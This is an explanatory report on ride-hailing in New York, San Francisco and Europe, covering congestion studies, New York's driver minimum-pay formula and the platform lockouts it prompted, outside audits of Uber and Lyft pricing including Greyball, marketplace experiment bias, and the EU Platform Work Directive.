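The most detailed evidence is now old and comes from San Francisco. Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, compared the city's traffic in 2010, when it had almost no ride-hailing, with 2016. They recorded the positions of the two largest platforms' empty cars every five seconds for six weeks. When a car disappeared from the data and reappeared elsewhere, they inferred that it had carried a passenger between the two points. To estimate what 2016 traffic would have been without ride-hailing,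 they ran the city's 2010 traffic model with the population, jobs and roads of 2016.

Weekday delays rose by 62% over the six years. By the model's estimate, they would have risen by 22% without ride-hailing, so ride-hailing accounts for almost two-thirds of the increase. Each ride-hailing car on a road replaced only about 0.3 other vehicles. Each stop for a passenger on a major road disrupted the kerb lane for an average of nearly two and a half minutes. Ride-hailing cars in San Francisco drove only about 20% of their miles without a passenger, compared with about half in New York, so keeping drivers busier would have removed only part of the extra traffic.

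Uber blamed deliveries and tourism instead. Erhardt and colleagues calculated that the extra tourists could have added at most 1% to trips within the city, while ride-hailing made up 15% of vehicle trips. They had no data to rule out deliveries. But delays grew most on the roads and at the times of day with the most ride-hailing, so delivery vans could explain the delays only if they followed the same pattern, including in the evening.

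The more recent *Economic and environmental benefits of automated electric vehicle ride-hailing services* (2024) also cites studies that found more driving and congestion after ride-hailing arrived in New York, Shenzhen, Mumbai and New Delhi. However, traffic in Manhattan has since sped up without a fall in hired-car trips. In 2025, the first full year of Manhattan's congestion charge, 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone and speeds inside it rose by 4.6%, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026). Ride-hailing trips there fell by 4.5%, but taxi trips rose by 17%, so the combined total rose slightly.

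### A minimum that rises with waiting time

The Taxi and Limousine Commission regulates both taxis and ride-hailing. Its formula starts with a rate per mile, to cover the driver's expenses, and a rate per minute, to pay for the driver's time. It then divides both by a utilisation rate:

minimum pay = (miles × mileage rate) / utilisation + (minutes × time rate) / utilisation

The utilisation rate is an average over all drivers, and driving to a pickup counts as idle time. In an example from the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025), which amended the formula, a trip worth $20 before the adjustment has to pay $40 if drivers carry passengers for half of their logged-in time.

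The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Minimum High-Volume For-Hire Driver Pay Rates to Increase 3.36%* (2026) lists the rates in force since March 2026 as $1.283 a mile and $0.681 a minute, including the utilisation adjustment for idle time. A 7.5-mile trip that takes 30 minutes must pay at least $9.62 for distance and $20.43 for time, a total of $30.05. Without the adjustment, the minimum would be about $17.48.

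This is a minimum for each trip, not an hourly wage, so a driver who waits longer than average between trips gets no extra pay.

Lower utilisation means a higher minimum. If the rate in the formula falls from 58% to 53%, the minimum rises by a factor of 58/53, or about 9%. Until 2025, the Commission checked the industry's actual utilisation every January. If it had been at least 53% in the previous year, the formula used 58%. If it had been lower, the formula used the actual figure from March. A very small change could therefore make a large difference:

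| Actual utilisation in the previous year | Rate in the formula | Minimum for a trip worth $20 before adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 58% | $34.48 |
| 53% | 58% | $34.48 |
| 52.9% | 52.9% | $37.81 |
| 50% | 50% | $40.00 |

From May 2023 to April 2024, actual utilisation was 53.3%, just above the line. Drivers made over 239 million app trips in 2024, according to Commission testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *tlc industry overview and trip statistics* (2025). At 2019's average pay of $16.20 a trip, falling just below the line would have cost the platforms about $370 million a year if every trip paid the minimum. This is only a rough estimate, because many trips pay more than the minimum and average pay has risen since 2019.

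### How to raise utilisation

Suppose drivers log 100,000 hours and carry passengers for 52,000 of them. A platform could get from 52% to 53% in several ways:

| What the platform does | Hours with passengers | Hours logged in | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52,000 | 100,000 | 52% |
| Finds more trips for waiting drivers | 53,000 | 100,000 | 53% |
| Takes on fewer new drivers | 52,000 | 98,100 | 53% |
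| Locks out waiting drivers | 52,000 | 98,100 | 53% |

A platform can give each driver more paid work by finding more trips or by taking on fewer drivers. Lockouts, which stop drivers from logging in or staying logged in when demand is low, have the same effect on the idle-time figures as taking on fewer drivers. But someone the platform never hired may have found another job, while a locked-out driver may be sitting in a car they rented for the day, waiting to get back in.

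The Commission had expected the platforms to take on fewer drivers. Its 2025 notice quotes the report behind the original rule, Parrott and Reich's *An Earnings Standard for New York City's App-Based Drivers* (2018), which predicted that the platforms would limit new drivers, line up each driver's next ride before the current one ended, and promote shared rides. Uber and Lyft did stop taking on drivers in April 2019, but the Commission says they kept adding drivers for many years without enough trips for them, and shared rides fell by about 95%. Koustas and colleagues found a similar decline in shared rides in Chicago, which had no pay rule, so the formula probably didn't cause the decline in New York.

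### Quotas in 2019

Lyft announced its first restrictions on when drivers could log in on 27 June 2019, less than five months after the formula took effect. Drivers could log in at any time only if they completed 100 rides in 30 days and accepted more than 90% of requests. Everyone else had to wait until demand was high enough. In October, Lyft raised the quota to 180 rides, at a time when the average Lyft vehicle was making 113 a month. Drivers who rented their cars through Lyft were exempt.

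Uber followed in September with a tier system. Drivers who had completed 1,000 trips in three months could work at any time. Those with fewer had to reserve hours in advance, and the busiest drivers chose first. For March 2020, Uber required 425 trips a month for unrestricted access, about twice the average for an Uber vehicle.

Drivers needed trips to get access to the app, but they couldn't get trips without it. As a result, a rule meant to pay drivers for waiting led some of them to spend more unpaid hours in their cars. A driver whom Vice calls Tariq slept in his car so that he could log in whenever a place opened up. Another told Vice that he was driving 30 to 40% more, but that his weekly income after expenses had fallen from $1,500 to $500 in a good week. Vice spoke to more than a dozen drivers, which is too few to show what happened to the average driver, but their accounts show how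 the quotas worked.

Lyft called the Commission's rules "misguided". Uber said it was responding to the rules and to a competitor's actions. The city also tried to limit empty driving directly. It required the platforms to cut the share of time their cars drove without passengers in the busiest part of Manhattan from 41% to 31%. Uber and Lyft defeated that rule in court by the end of 2019. The lockouts continued until the pandemic.

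### Lockouts in the middle of a shift

In May 2024 Uber began locking drivers out again, this time without a quota or warning. Bloomberg News' *Uber is locking out NYC drivers mid-shift to lower minimum pay* (2024) reported that the lockouts sometimes lasted over an hour. Nikoloz Tsulukidze, a full-time driver, said Uber locked him out four or five times a day. He said he used to make $300 to $350 in ten hours and now barely made $170. Another driver told amNewYork he had lost about 40% of the income he expected that summer.

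Uber and Lyft blamed the formula and each other. The Commission had originally planned a separate utilisation rate for each company but was still using an industry-wide average. If Uber's drivers log three-quarters of the hours and are busy 54% of the time, while Lyft's are busy 48% of the time, the average is 52.5%. Both companies then have to pay the higher minimum, even though Uber is above 53%. An Uber spokesperson said the rule "bizarrely holds Uber responsible for Lyft's failures". Lyft said the formula favoured Uber, whose drivers were busier, and announced in June that it would start lockouts too.

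Uber had a point about the average, because each company's efforts to keep drivers busy also reduced what its competitor had to pay. Lockouts spread for a related reason. Many drivers locked out of one app switched to the other, which lowered its utilisation and gave that company a reason to lock them out too.

On 31 July 2024, the city made a deal with Uber and Lyft. Bloomberg Law's *Uber and Lyft Strike NYC Deal to Scale Back Driver Lockouts* (2024) reported that the city dropped its threat of new pay rules and the companies promised fewer lockouts. According to City Limits, Uber aimed to end them by early September if Lyft's annual utilisation stayed above an agreed level. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' union, called the deal "phony" because Lyft might need more lockouts to meet Uber's condition.

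While the companies were supposed to be phasing out lockouts, Bloomberg journalists collected over 7,300 screenshots of them from nearly 900 drivers. The results, described in GIJN's *Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies’ Labor Lockouts*, show lockouts at almost every hour of the day. Uber shut out 81 drivers during periods when it had guaranteed them access. More than 430 lockouts happened near areas with surge pricing, and in nearly half of those cases the surge then increased.

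Drivers chose whether to send screenshots, so these numbers can't show how often a typical driver was locked out. But they conflict with Uber's explanation that it restricted access when demand was too low. The platforms may sometimes have created a shortage by keeping drivers offline, as the drivers at Reagan National did by logging off. Some of these surges were probably growing anyway, though.

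Neither company denied the lockouts. An Uber spokesperson said "lockouts are horrible" but that the alternative was to remove some drivers from the app altogether. Removal would have been worse for those drivers, but the Commission had wanted the platforms to avoid the problem by hiring fewer people. Lockouts let the platforms keep a large pool of drivers for busy hours without paying for it in quiet ones.

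Uber stopped the lockouts in early September 2024, and Lyft stopped later. In October, the city's comptroller, Brad Lander, accused the companies of exploiting a loophole that could cost drivers hundreds of millions of dollars (NYC Comptroller, *Comptroller Lander, Taxi Workers Alliance Demand an End*, 2024). In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Uber and Lyft had illegally coordinated to limit drivers' pay.

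### Did drivers earn more?

Koustas and colleagues analysed nearly 500 million trips from 2017 to 2019. They compared June 2018, before the formula, with June 2019:

| Average | June 2018 | June 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay per trip | $14.87 | $16.20 | +8.9% |
| Driver's pay per logged-in hour | $28.27 | $30.75 | +8.8% |
| Driver's pay per week | $918 | $994 | +8.2% |
| Passenger's wait | 5.8 minutes | 4.8 minutes | −17.6% |

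The pay figures are before expenses. The platforms absorbed part of the pay increase, since their share of fares fell from 15% to 12.5%. Fares rose by 5.9%, but they followed a similar pattern in Chicago, so the formula may not have caused much of the rise. Parrott and Reich had helped to shape the policy they were assessing, though their trip records covered every major platform.

Koustas and colleagues describe their results as the combined effect of several changes, including a limit on vehicle numbers and the freeze on new drivers. Their figures for June 2019 stop on the 23rd, four days before Lyft announced its restrictions, so they show the formula's effects before the lockouts began.

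Later hourly pay figures could also fail to reflect the harm. Suppose a driver earns $300 in a ten-hour shift, or $30 an hour. If the platform locks her out for two of those hours and she earns $240 in the other eight, her pay per logged-in hour is still $30, even though her pay per hour in the car has fallen to $24.

Ghasemi, de Ruijter and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets*, are less optimistic. They write that higher pay in New York attracted more drivers and left each with fewer trips. The trip records don't support this for early 2019, when the platforms had stopped hiring and utilisation was slightly higher than a year earlier. Their simulation of two platforms in Amsterdam is more useful. More people drove when they were guaranteed a wage equal to what they could earn elsewhere and couldn't be locked out, but average income didn't improve. When the platforms could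 lock drivers out, those who remained earned more, many others lost their work, and service got worse. The results don't transfer directly to New York, because the simulated rule guarantees an hourly wage and the lockouts last all day. But they show how average pay can rise even as some drivers lose out.

The Commission's figures are mixed. It testified that earnings rose in 2024, the year of the lockouts, but its February 2026 report puts median weekly earnings at roughly $1,100 to $1,400 before expenses, similar to the range since 2021. The minimum rates have risen with inflation since then, so weekly earnings have probably lost some of their value. The formula very likely raised pay per trip, and in its first months it probably raised weekly pay too. Drivers the platforms often locked out could still have ended up earning less than before.

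### What the Commission changed

In June 2025 the Commission stopped adjusting the utilisation rate automatically. The formula now uses 53.3% for time and 68.5% for distance, and the Commission can change these figures only by amending the rule. The rate for distance is higher because drivers can park while they wait. Both rates are from the year before the 2024 lockouts, so the lockouts didn't inflate them.

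A platform must now give a driver 72 hours' notice before restricting access on a given day. Once a driver has logged in, the platform must keep the app open to them for 16 hours. There are exceptions, including for drivers who refuse or cancel too many trips. Each violation carries a $500 fine. The rule makes sudden lockouts in the middle of a shift much harder, but still allows lockouts with notice.

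The Commission said that the changes raised the minimum for its 7.5-mile sample trip by 5% compared with 2024. Drivers comparing their pay with the spring of 2025 saw something different. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay Rates* shows that in August the rate per mile fell from $1.414 to $1.241, while the rate per minute rose from $0.605 to $0.659:

| Trip | Minimum in July 2025 | Minimum in August 2025 | Change |
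|---|---|---|---|
| 2 miles in 20 minutes | $14.93 | $15.66 | +4.9% |
| 7.5 miles in 30 minutes | $28.76 | $29.08 | +1.1% |
| 20 miles in 30 minutes | $46.43 | $44.59 | −4.0% |

Minimum pay fell for any trip that averaged more than about 19 miles an hour. One driver called the 5% figure misleading in a public comment on the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Minimum Pay Rule Amendment*, and it was misleading for drivers who mostly made long, fast trips.

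The Commission raised both rates by 3.36% in March 2026, in line with inflation. In a Commission survey of drivers that spring with almost 4,000 responses, 42.1% said that app companies, dispatch bases or vehicle fleets treated them unfairly, according to Staten Islander's *New York City Taxi Drivers Made Their Voices Heard* (2026). In July, the city proposed rules to carry out a new law protecting drivers, including from retaliation, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP NOH Requirements for HVFHV Services and Protections for Drivers* (2026). In November, the mayor nominated three worker advocates to represent drivers' interests, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Nominates Three Worker Advocates to Fight for Taxi Drivers* (2026).

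Fixing the utilisation rate removed the reward for lockouts, but it also weakened the incentive the formula was meant to create. If a platform adds too many drivers, minimum pay doesn't rise until the Commission amends the rule. The city now relies more on its cap on vehicle licences, which has stopped almost all new ones except those for wheelchair-accessible cars. In February 2026, New York had 103,618 licensed for-hire vehicles, 14% fewer than in August 2019.

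The old formula failed as Goodhart's law would predict. Utilisation was a reasonable proxy for unpaid waiting only while the apps recorded all of it, and the companies that had to pay for waiting also decided when a driver counted as available. They met the target partly by cutting the working hours of the drivers it was meant to protect. The Commission could have kept an adjustable rate and removed the reward for lockouts by counting locked-out time as waiting time. In the example of 100,000 hours, utilisation would then have stayed at 52%. Counting it would require records of every driver who tried to work and couldn't, and the 2025 rule now requires platforms to report when they keep a vehicle offline to manage supply.

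## How were the unintended effects detected?

When a platform locks a driver out of its app, only the platform and the driver know. New York's taxi regulator had records of the city's app trips in the summer of 2024, but there was no public count of the drivers who had tried to work and couldn't, so Bloomberg's journalists had to compile one from drivers' screenshots. Other outside researchers have a similar problem, because only the operator can see the whole system, while everyone else sees a single screen or street.

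### Complaints and street counts

People who suffer a harm often notice it first, because they don't need data to see it. Their complaints can also reveal problems that nobody had thought to measure, such as drivers meeting head-on at the top of Baxter Street. Complaints are much less useful for finding a cause. Los Angeles, for example, couldn't tell how many of its traffic complaints had to do with Waze. Street counts show how large a problem is, but not why drivers turned off the motorway.

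Complaints are least useful for detecting harms that show up only in a comparison. A passenger can complain that $40 is too much for a trip, but can't tell whether the next person would pay $30. Consumer complaints prompted the largest recent test of ride prices, according to Consumer Reports (2026), but many people had to look at the same trip to find out whether the complaints were justified.

### Forty-three simulated customers

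The first detailed audit of Uber's prices, *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2015), used simulated customers. It ran 43 copies of a script that behaved exactly like the passenger app, each with its own account and credit card. Every five seconds, each copy sent Uber a location and received the surge multiplier, the estimated wait and the positions of the eight nearest cars of each type, without ever ordering a ride.

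The researchers spread the 43 clients over midtown Manhattan for two weeks in April 2015 and then over downtown San Francisco for another two, close enough together to catch nearly every car. To check this, they replayed New York's 2013 taxi records through a simulator that, like Uber, showed only the eight nearest cars. Their method found 97% of the taxis. They also put all 43 clients in one place for an hour at a time. No surge appeared where they expected none, such as in residential neighbourhoods at 4 a.m., so the audit itself didn't seem to be raising prices.

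Uber divided each city into zones and reset each zone's price multiplier every five minutes. The odd shapes of some zones suggested that somebody had drawn them by hand. The clients covered four zones in each city. Prices were above normal 14% of the time in Manhattan and 57% in San Francisco, where the multiplier reached 4.1.

Two people a few metres apart on either side of a zone boundary could therefore see very different fares. Around Times Square, a passenger could have got a lower multiplier 10 to 20% of the time by ordering from the next zone and walking there before the car arrived. The walk would have taken less than seven minutes and, in more than half of these cases, saved at least half the normal fare.

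The audit also found inconsistent prices within a single zone. In February, 90% of surges lasted for a multiple of five minutes. By April, 40% lasted less than a minute, because a client briefly received a different multiplier before returning to the current one. These episodes usually lasted 20 to 30 seconds, and about 90% of them affected only one of the 43 clients. The temporary multiplier always matched the one from the previous five minutes.

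Someone with only one phone would have seen the same brief price changes, but couldn't have known that everyone else's price had stayed the same. Chen and colleagues reported the problem to Uber in August 2015. They had found the pattern, but explaining it required access to Uber's code. Uber's engineers quickly traced it to a bug that sent out-of-date multipliers to random customers. The old multiplier was usually lower, so most of those affected could have paid less than their neighbours.

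The audit was less successful at explaining how the price was set. Multipliers rose when waits lengthened and when there were only slightly more cars than bookings, but the best model explained only 57% of the variation in the next multiplier. The researchers also found that when one zone was more expensive than its neighbours, slightly more new cars appeared there and far fewer passengers seemed to book. However, they inferred bookings from cars disappearing from the map, which also happens when drivers log off. Uber gave cars a new identity each time they came online, so the researchers couldn't follow drivers across sessions or test whether they were logging off together to raise fares.

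Contracts also limited the research. Uber required anyone who signed up as a driver to agree not to collect data from the driver app, so the researchers did not use it. Uber's terms of service also prevented them from publishing their data, according to Chen and colleagues' project page. The findings went out of date quickly. Two years later, Uber was resetting its multipliers in Houston every two minutes across a grid of small hexagons.

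Price scraping, the automatic collection of quoted prices, takes less work than simulating customers and can cover many more places. Schröder and colleagues used it to get price estimates from 59 urban areas, but they couldn't see how many drivers were online. Scraped data from an official feed may also differ from what customers see. Uber's feed for outside developers contained no out-of-date multipliers in April 2015, so an auditor relying on it would have missed the bug.

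### The same ride at different prices

By 2026, Uber and Lyft were quoting a single upfront fare, often with a discount, so an auditor could no longer just compare multipliers. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* describes a test in March and April of that year with 174 volunteers. They checked fares on 30 routes in 17 states, half on Uber and half on Lyft, and took screenshots. Others bought rides in Portland, Oregon.

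All 30 routes had at least two groups of prices that were 5% or more apart. The median gap between the lowest and highest groups was about 50%. On one Lyft route across Kansas City, 55 volunteers saw 29 different prices, from under $31 to around $65.

The volunteers priced each route within a few minutes of each other, and often within the same minute. In Phoenix, 18 people recorded an Uber fare at 5:47 p.m. Their fares before discounts were about $55, $57, $58 or $60, a spread of roughly 9%. After discounts, the fares ran from $41.21 to $56.96, a spread of 38%. Much of that difference came from promotions, which both companies admit to personalising, though they deny personalising the base fare. Consumer Reports doesn't dispute the denial, but questions whether market conditions explain all the differences.

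Uber objected that a screenshot shows the time only to the minute, while Uber's prices can change within seconds. It also holds each customer's fare while they decide, so two people who take screenshots at the same time may have requested their fares at different moments. In the part of the data that Uber received, over 80% of fares before discounts were within 5% of the median for the route.

That figure is consistent with the 50% gap. On a route with 50 volunteers, nearly ten could be more than 5% from the median, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups depends on them. The gap also tends to grow as more people take part. It is a fair measure of how badly an unlucky passenger can do compared with a lucky one, but a poor guide to the difference between two typical passengers. When CBS News' *Traffic, distance and algorithms?* had eight people in Los Angeles compare five rides with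 their phones side by side, the fares often differed by only a few cents.

However, second-by-second price changes don't explain everything in the data. On one Florida route, more than 40 people saw Uber fares between $65.93 and $65.99, which would be unlikely if fares were changing constantly. But a woman who checked the route at about the same time, with no discount, saw $94.96. Market conditions, an imprecise location or another bug like the one in 2015 might explain her fare, but screenshots can't show which. Consumer Reports acknowledges that it didn't control for driver supply, routing, location errors or network delays, because outsiders generally can't get that data.

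Both companies also suggested that dozens of people checking one route could have looked like a rise in demand. Christo Wilson, who worked on the 2015 audit, doubted that so few people could have such a large effect in big cities. His own test clients hadn't triggered a surge in quiet areas, but that check was from the winter of 2013–14, and by 2017 Uber's formula in Houston did count people opening the app. The companies' explanation is therefore possible, but other factors would have to contribute a lot to produce a 50% gap. Repeating the test with volunteers in groups of different sizes would settle the question fairly easily.

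Nearly half of the prices in the test came with an apparent discount, and Consumer Reports judged about 11% of those discounts to be fake because the passenger still paid roughly what others paid without one. Uber rightly points out that this method can count a genuine discount as fake. For example, if most people see $10 and one person's trip really costs $12, a genuine $1 discount brings it to $11. But on a short trip in Miami, 19 of the 24 people promised a discount ended up within a dollar of the $14.95 that another volunteer paid without one. If these had been genuine discounts from varying fares, the final prices would probably have been more scattered.

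In July 2026, Consumer Reports asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Uber's and Lyft's pricing, with a petition signed by 32,330 people. An agency that can demand the companies' records could compare each fare with the conditions at the moment the company calculated it.

### Asking for the company's own records

In the UK and the EU, people can already obtain some of those records, because Article 15 of the GDPR gives them the right to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. Researchers can combine the data from many such requests into an audit, as Binns and colleagues did with the records of 258 Uber drivers.

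The drivers signed affidavits that let Worker Info Exchange request their data from Uber for them. For each driver, Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files from different parts of its systems, most of them spreadsheets. The researchers worked out what the columns meant from Uber's guide, weekly earnings reports and conversations with drivers. They also wrote a tool for Worker Info Exchange's staff to clean and join the files on a laptop in its offices. For the audit, the researchers built a separate program that removed names and replaced driver IDs with codes, so they worked only with data that didn't identify drivers directly.

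These records included data that no simulated customer could have collected, such as years of past trips and the passenger's fare, which the app no longer showed to drivers. But companies design their records for their own purposes. Uber's files, for example, had no trip number linking a fare to the driver's pay, so Binns and colleagues had to match the two by time.

The meaning of a column can also change while its name stays the same. Until February 2022, the "original fare" column held the price the passenger had paid, which the researchers confirmed with drivers. A separate file listed Uber's commission, which always came to the correct 20 or 25%. That month, the commission entries disappeared and "original fare" apparently stopped matching what passengers paid. Uber was then changing its payment system, partly to comply with the Supreme Court ruling on drivers' rights. Passengers began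 paying Uber directly, and Uber said a service fee was no longer a suitable way to collect its share.

The column seemed to return to its old meaning a year later, when dynamic pay began in London. The earlier change left the researchers without take rates for the year they most needed for comparison, though there is no evidence that Uber made it to frustrate an audit. It could also have misled them badly. If a passenger paid £20, the driver got £15 and the column held £16, for example, calculating Uber's take rate from the column would have given 6% instead of 25%, with no error message. The researchers caught the change because they had a second record to check against and drivers who knew what some passengers had paid.

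Access requests suit questions about pay because every paid trip leaves a record. Lockouts were harder to study, since the driver's main evidence was a message on the screen. GIJN describes how Bloomberg set up a WhatsApp line where drivers could send screenshots and answer short questions by pressing buttons. About 1% of the city's registered drivers took part over three weeks. To save drivers' time, reporters didn't ask them to give locations as cross streets or map pins. Reporters checked each image's date, time and company. They also collected prices at 83 addresses every ten minutes, which let them look for lockouts near surges.

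### When inspectors saw a different app

A regulator can avoid relying on volunteers by requiring every platform to hand over its trip records, as New York does. Such records cover almost all drivers, including those who would never join a campaign, but they contain only what the rules require. In New York, they did not include the time drivers spent locked out of the apps.

Records that companies must hand over can also be wrong. Portland's city auditor found in 2016 that the transport bureau had never verified the ride data companies sent it. Officials said they trusted the companies, according to City of Portland's *Audit recommendations resonate in wake of Uber news*. The bureau therefore couldn't be sure it was collecting all the fees it was owed, and it couldn't measure how often customers had problems.

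The bureau also carried out surprise inspections, in which officials posed as passengers. The auditor warned that these stopped working if a driver or company recognised the inspector. In March 2017, the New York Times revealed that Uber had a tool, called Greyball, for recognising inspectors.

Greyball picked out accounts whose credit cards seemed to belong to government workers, and requests made near enforcement agencies. It could then show those users a false version of the app, with fake cars or no cars, and cancel any ride they ordered. Uber began operating in Portland without permits in December 2014. Fortune's *Portland Says Uber Used Dirty Tricks to Dodge a Lot of Its Regulators* (2017) reports that Greyball blocked 17 accounts there, 16 of them belonging to officials, and refused 29 ride requests from enforcement officers. Uber stopped using Greyball in the city in April 2015, when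 it got permission to operate.

Uber first defended Greyball as a way to refuse rides to people who broke its terms of service, such as those who wanted to harm drivers or help officials set up stings. After the Times report, it said it would stop using the tool against regulators. Portland did not fine Uber. The city also investigated Lyft and found no evidence that Lyft had done anything similar.

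In the 2015 audit, Chen and colleagues considered whether Uber might be feeding their clients false data, but assumed it would simply have banned them. That assumption looks less safe because Uber already had Greyball, its software for deceiving selected accounts. That doesn't mean Uber deceived the researchers. The cars on their screens followed realistic daily patterns, and Uber's engineers confirmed their oddest finding. But an outside auditor needs to check that other users see the same thing, for example by comparing results with ordinary customers' screens or drivers' records.

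### Ten riders and five cars

The companies have the fullest view of their own systems and can experiment on them. The usual method, an A/B test, gives a random half of users a new version of the product and compares them with the other half. The results can mislead when the two halves affect each other, as they do on a congested road or on a ride-hailing platform, where they compete for the same cars.

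Suppose ten riders want a car and only five cars are free. A new version of the app takes fewer taps to book, so riders who have it reach the cars first:

| What the platform does | Riders with the old version who get a car | Riders with the new version who get a car |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the old version | 5 of 10 | None have it |
| Runs an A/B test | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Gives everyone the new version | None have it | 5 of 10 |

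The new version adds no trips and only changes who gets them, so when everyone has it, five riders still go without a car. But the A/B test suggests that it raises a rider's chance of getting one from 20% to 80%. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) explains that each purchase by a customer in the test group leaves less for the control group, which exaggerates the difference between the groups. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) cites earlier studies in which simple tests in online marketplaces overstated effects by up to 100%.

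Splitting the drivers causes a similar problem. *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (2021) describes how Lyft compared two ways of paying drivers to move to busy areas. If a rider had five nearby drivers on the new scheme and three on the old, the analysts doubled each number to estimate how many would have been nearby if all drivers were on that scheme. But drivers on the old scheme were still responding to prices that depended partly on where drivers on the new scheme had gone.

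A switchback experiment solves the problem in the ten-rider example by giving all ten riders the old version for one period and the new version for the next. Each period produces five trips, so the experiment correctly measures no effect. DoorDash used switchbacks for its delivery system because simple A/B tests were often ineffective there (Kastelman and Ramesh, 2018). Google tested its routing surcharges in a similar way.

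Switchbacks can also mislead, because the effects of one rule can last into the other's turn. If a new pricing rule draws most of the cars to the airport, the old rule starts its next turn with too few cars in the centre, which makes the old rule look worse than it is. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) calls this carryover and offers a way to test how long it lasts. Switching less often reduces carryover, as *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) points out, but it leaves fewer periods to compare in a typical two-week test.

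A platform that alternates between two versions every hour will use the same one from 8 to 9 a.m. every day, because a day has an even number of hours. It could then mistake the effect of the morning rush for an effect of that version. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) proposes periods of random length instead.

Neither an A/B test nor a switchback measures harm to people who leave no data in the platform's records. If a new matching rule makes more cars stop on a narrow street, the records will show shorter waits for passengers but not the cyclist who has to swerve around the cars or the resident they wake up. A two-week test will also miss effects that take months, such as drivers giving up the job or learning to game the new rule. Companies could measure some of this with street surveys and longer trials, but they would first have to suspect a harm outside their own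 records.

### Who noticed first

In most of these cases, the people affected noticed the problem long before anyone measured it. The main exceptions are Uber's out-of-date prices and Greyball, where the victims could see only their own screens and had no reason to think that other people's looked different. The drivers who logged off together were the first to know about that tactic, and Chen and colleagues cite a driver's blog that discussed it in 2014.

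| Harm | Who noticed first | By what means | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-through traffic in Leonia | Residents and local officials | Daily experience, then traffic figures | Residents noticed as it happened, but its size was still in dispute in 2022 |
| Crashes on Baxter Street | Residents | Seeing the crashes | A few months from the reports in early 2018 to the one-way rules |
| Apps directing drivers towards the Skirball Fire | Los Angeles police, who warned the public | Events during the fire | Police gave the warning while the fire was burning |
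| Fourfold fares during the Sydney siege | Passengers | Fares on their phones | The same day |
| Shortages that drivers created | The drivers themselves | Blog and forum posts, then a television report | About five years from the 2014 blog to the report on Reagan National |
| Out-of-date surge prices | Chen and colleagues | 43 simulated customers | About four months from the first signs to the report to Uber |
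| Longer unpaid waits in the UK | Drivers | Their own shifts, then data access requests | Over two years from the start of dynamic pay to the published audit |
| Lockouts in New York in 2024 | Drivers | Messages on their phones, then pooled screenshots | About three months from the first lockouts to systematic collection |
| Different prices for the same ride | Passengers | Complaints, then volunteers' screenshots | Unknown, but up to ten years after upfront pricing began around 2016 |
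| False app views for Portland's inspectors | The New York Times, among outsiders | A newspaper investigation | 27 months from Greyball's first use in the city |

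## Does it help to make platforms disclose their rules?

Drivers and auditors have mostly had to work out a platform's rules from its behaviour. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires platforms to explain them. In principle, drivers can then challenge bad decisions and make better choices of their own. But drivers might also use the explanations to exploit the rules, competitors might learn from them, and platforms might make them too vague to be informative.

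### What the directive requires

The directive's rules on software protect everyone who works through a platform, including the self-employed. They apply to any system that makes or supports decisions that significantly affect those people, such as setting the price of a single job. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, they apply even when a decision isn't fully automated, so a platform can't avoid them by having an employee approve whatever the software suggests.

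Under Article 9, a platform must describe in plain language the main parameters of its automated decisions, their relative importance, and how a driver's data or behaviour affects the outcome. Drivers get a short version by their first working day and before any change that affects their working conditions. They can ask for a detailed version at any time.

Disclosure could settle some old arguments, such as whether drivers who refuse trips get fewer offers. Uber's drivers in the UK suspected this, but the directive doesn't apply there. A platform in Milan that made refusals a main parameter in allocating trips would have to tell its drivers. It would also have to tell them if their past behaviour had much influence on the pay it offered.

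Article 10 requires human oversight. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how individual automated decisions affect the people who work through it, with workers' representatives involved. The staff responsible must have the authority to override the software, and the platform can't dismiss or discipline them for overriding it. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account.

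Article 11 gives drivers a right to an explanation of any decision that software made or supported, and to a review with a written answer within two weeks. If the platform suspends an account or refuses to pay for completed work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If a decision infringed a driver's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate the driver.

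Drivers who count as employees get more protection. The directive makes that status easier to prove by presuming employment where the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the driver. A platform must not use its software to put undue pressure on employees, which might rule out some of the messages that urge drivers to keep driving. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must also pay reasonable costs for an expert to help the workers' representatives examine planned changes to the software, which few drivers could assess without such help.

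Data protection authorities enforce the main rules on software where those rules concern personal data. They can fine a platform up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Where drivers can use such rules

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, that only four had done so. They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had complied in part. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted three, not including Lithuania.

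France, Germany and the Netherlands are missing from the list. An EU directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so most European drivers can't yet enforce the new rights against a platform. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to adopt the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

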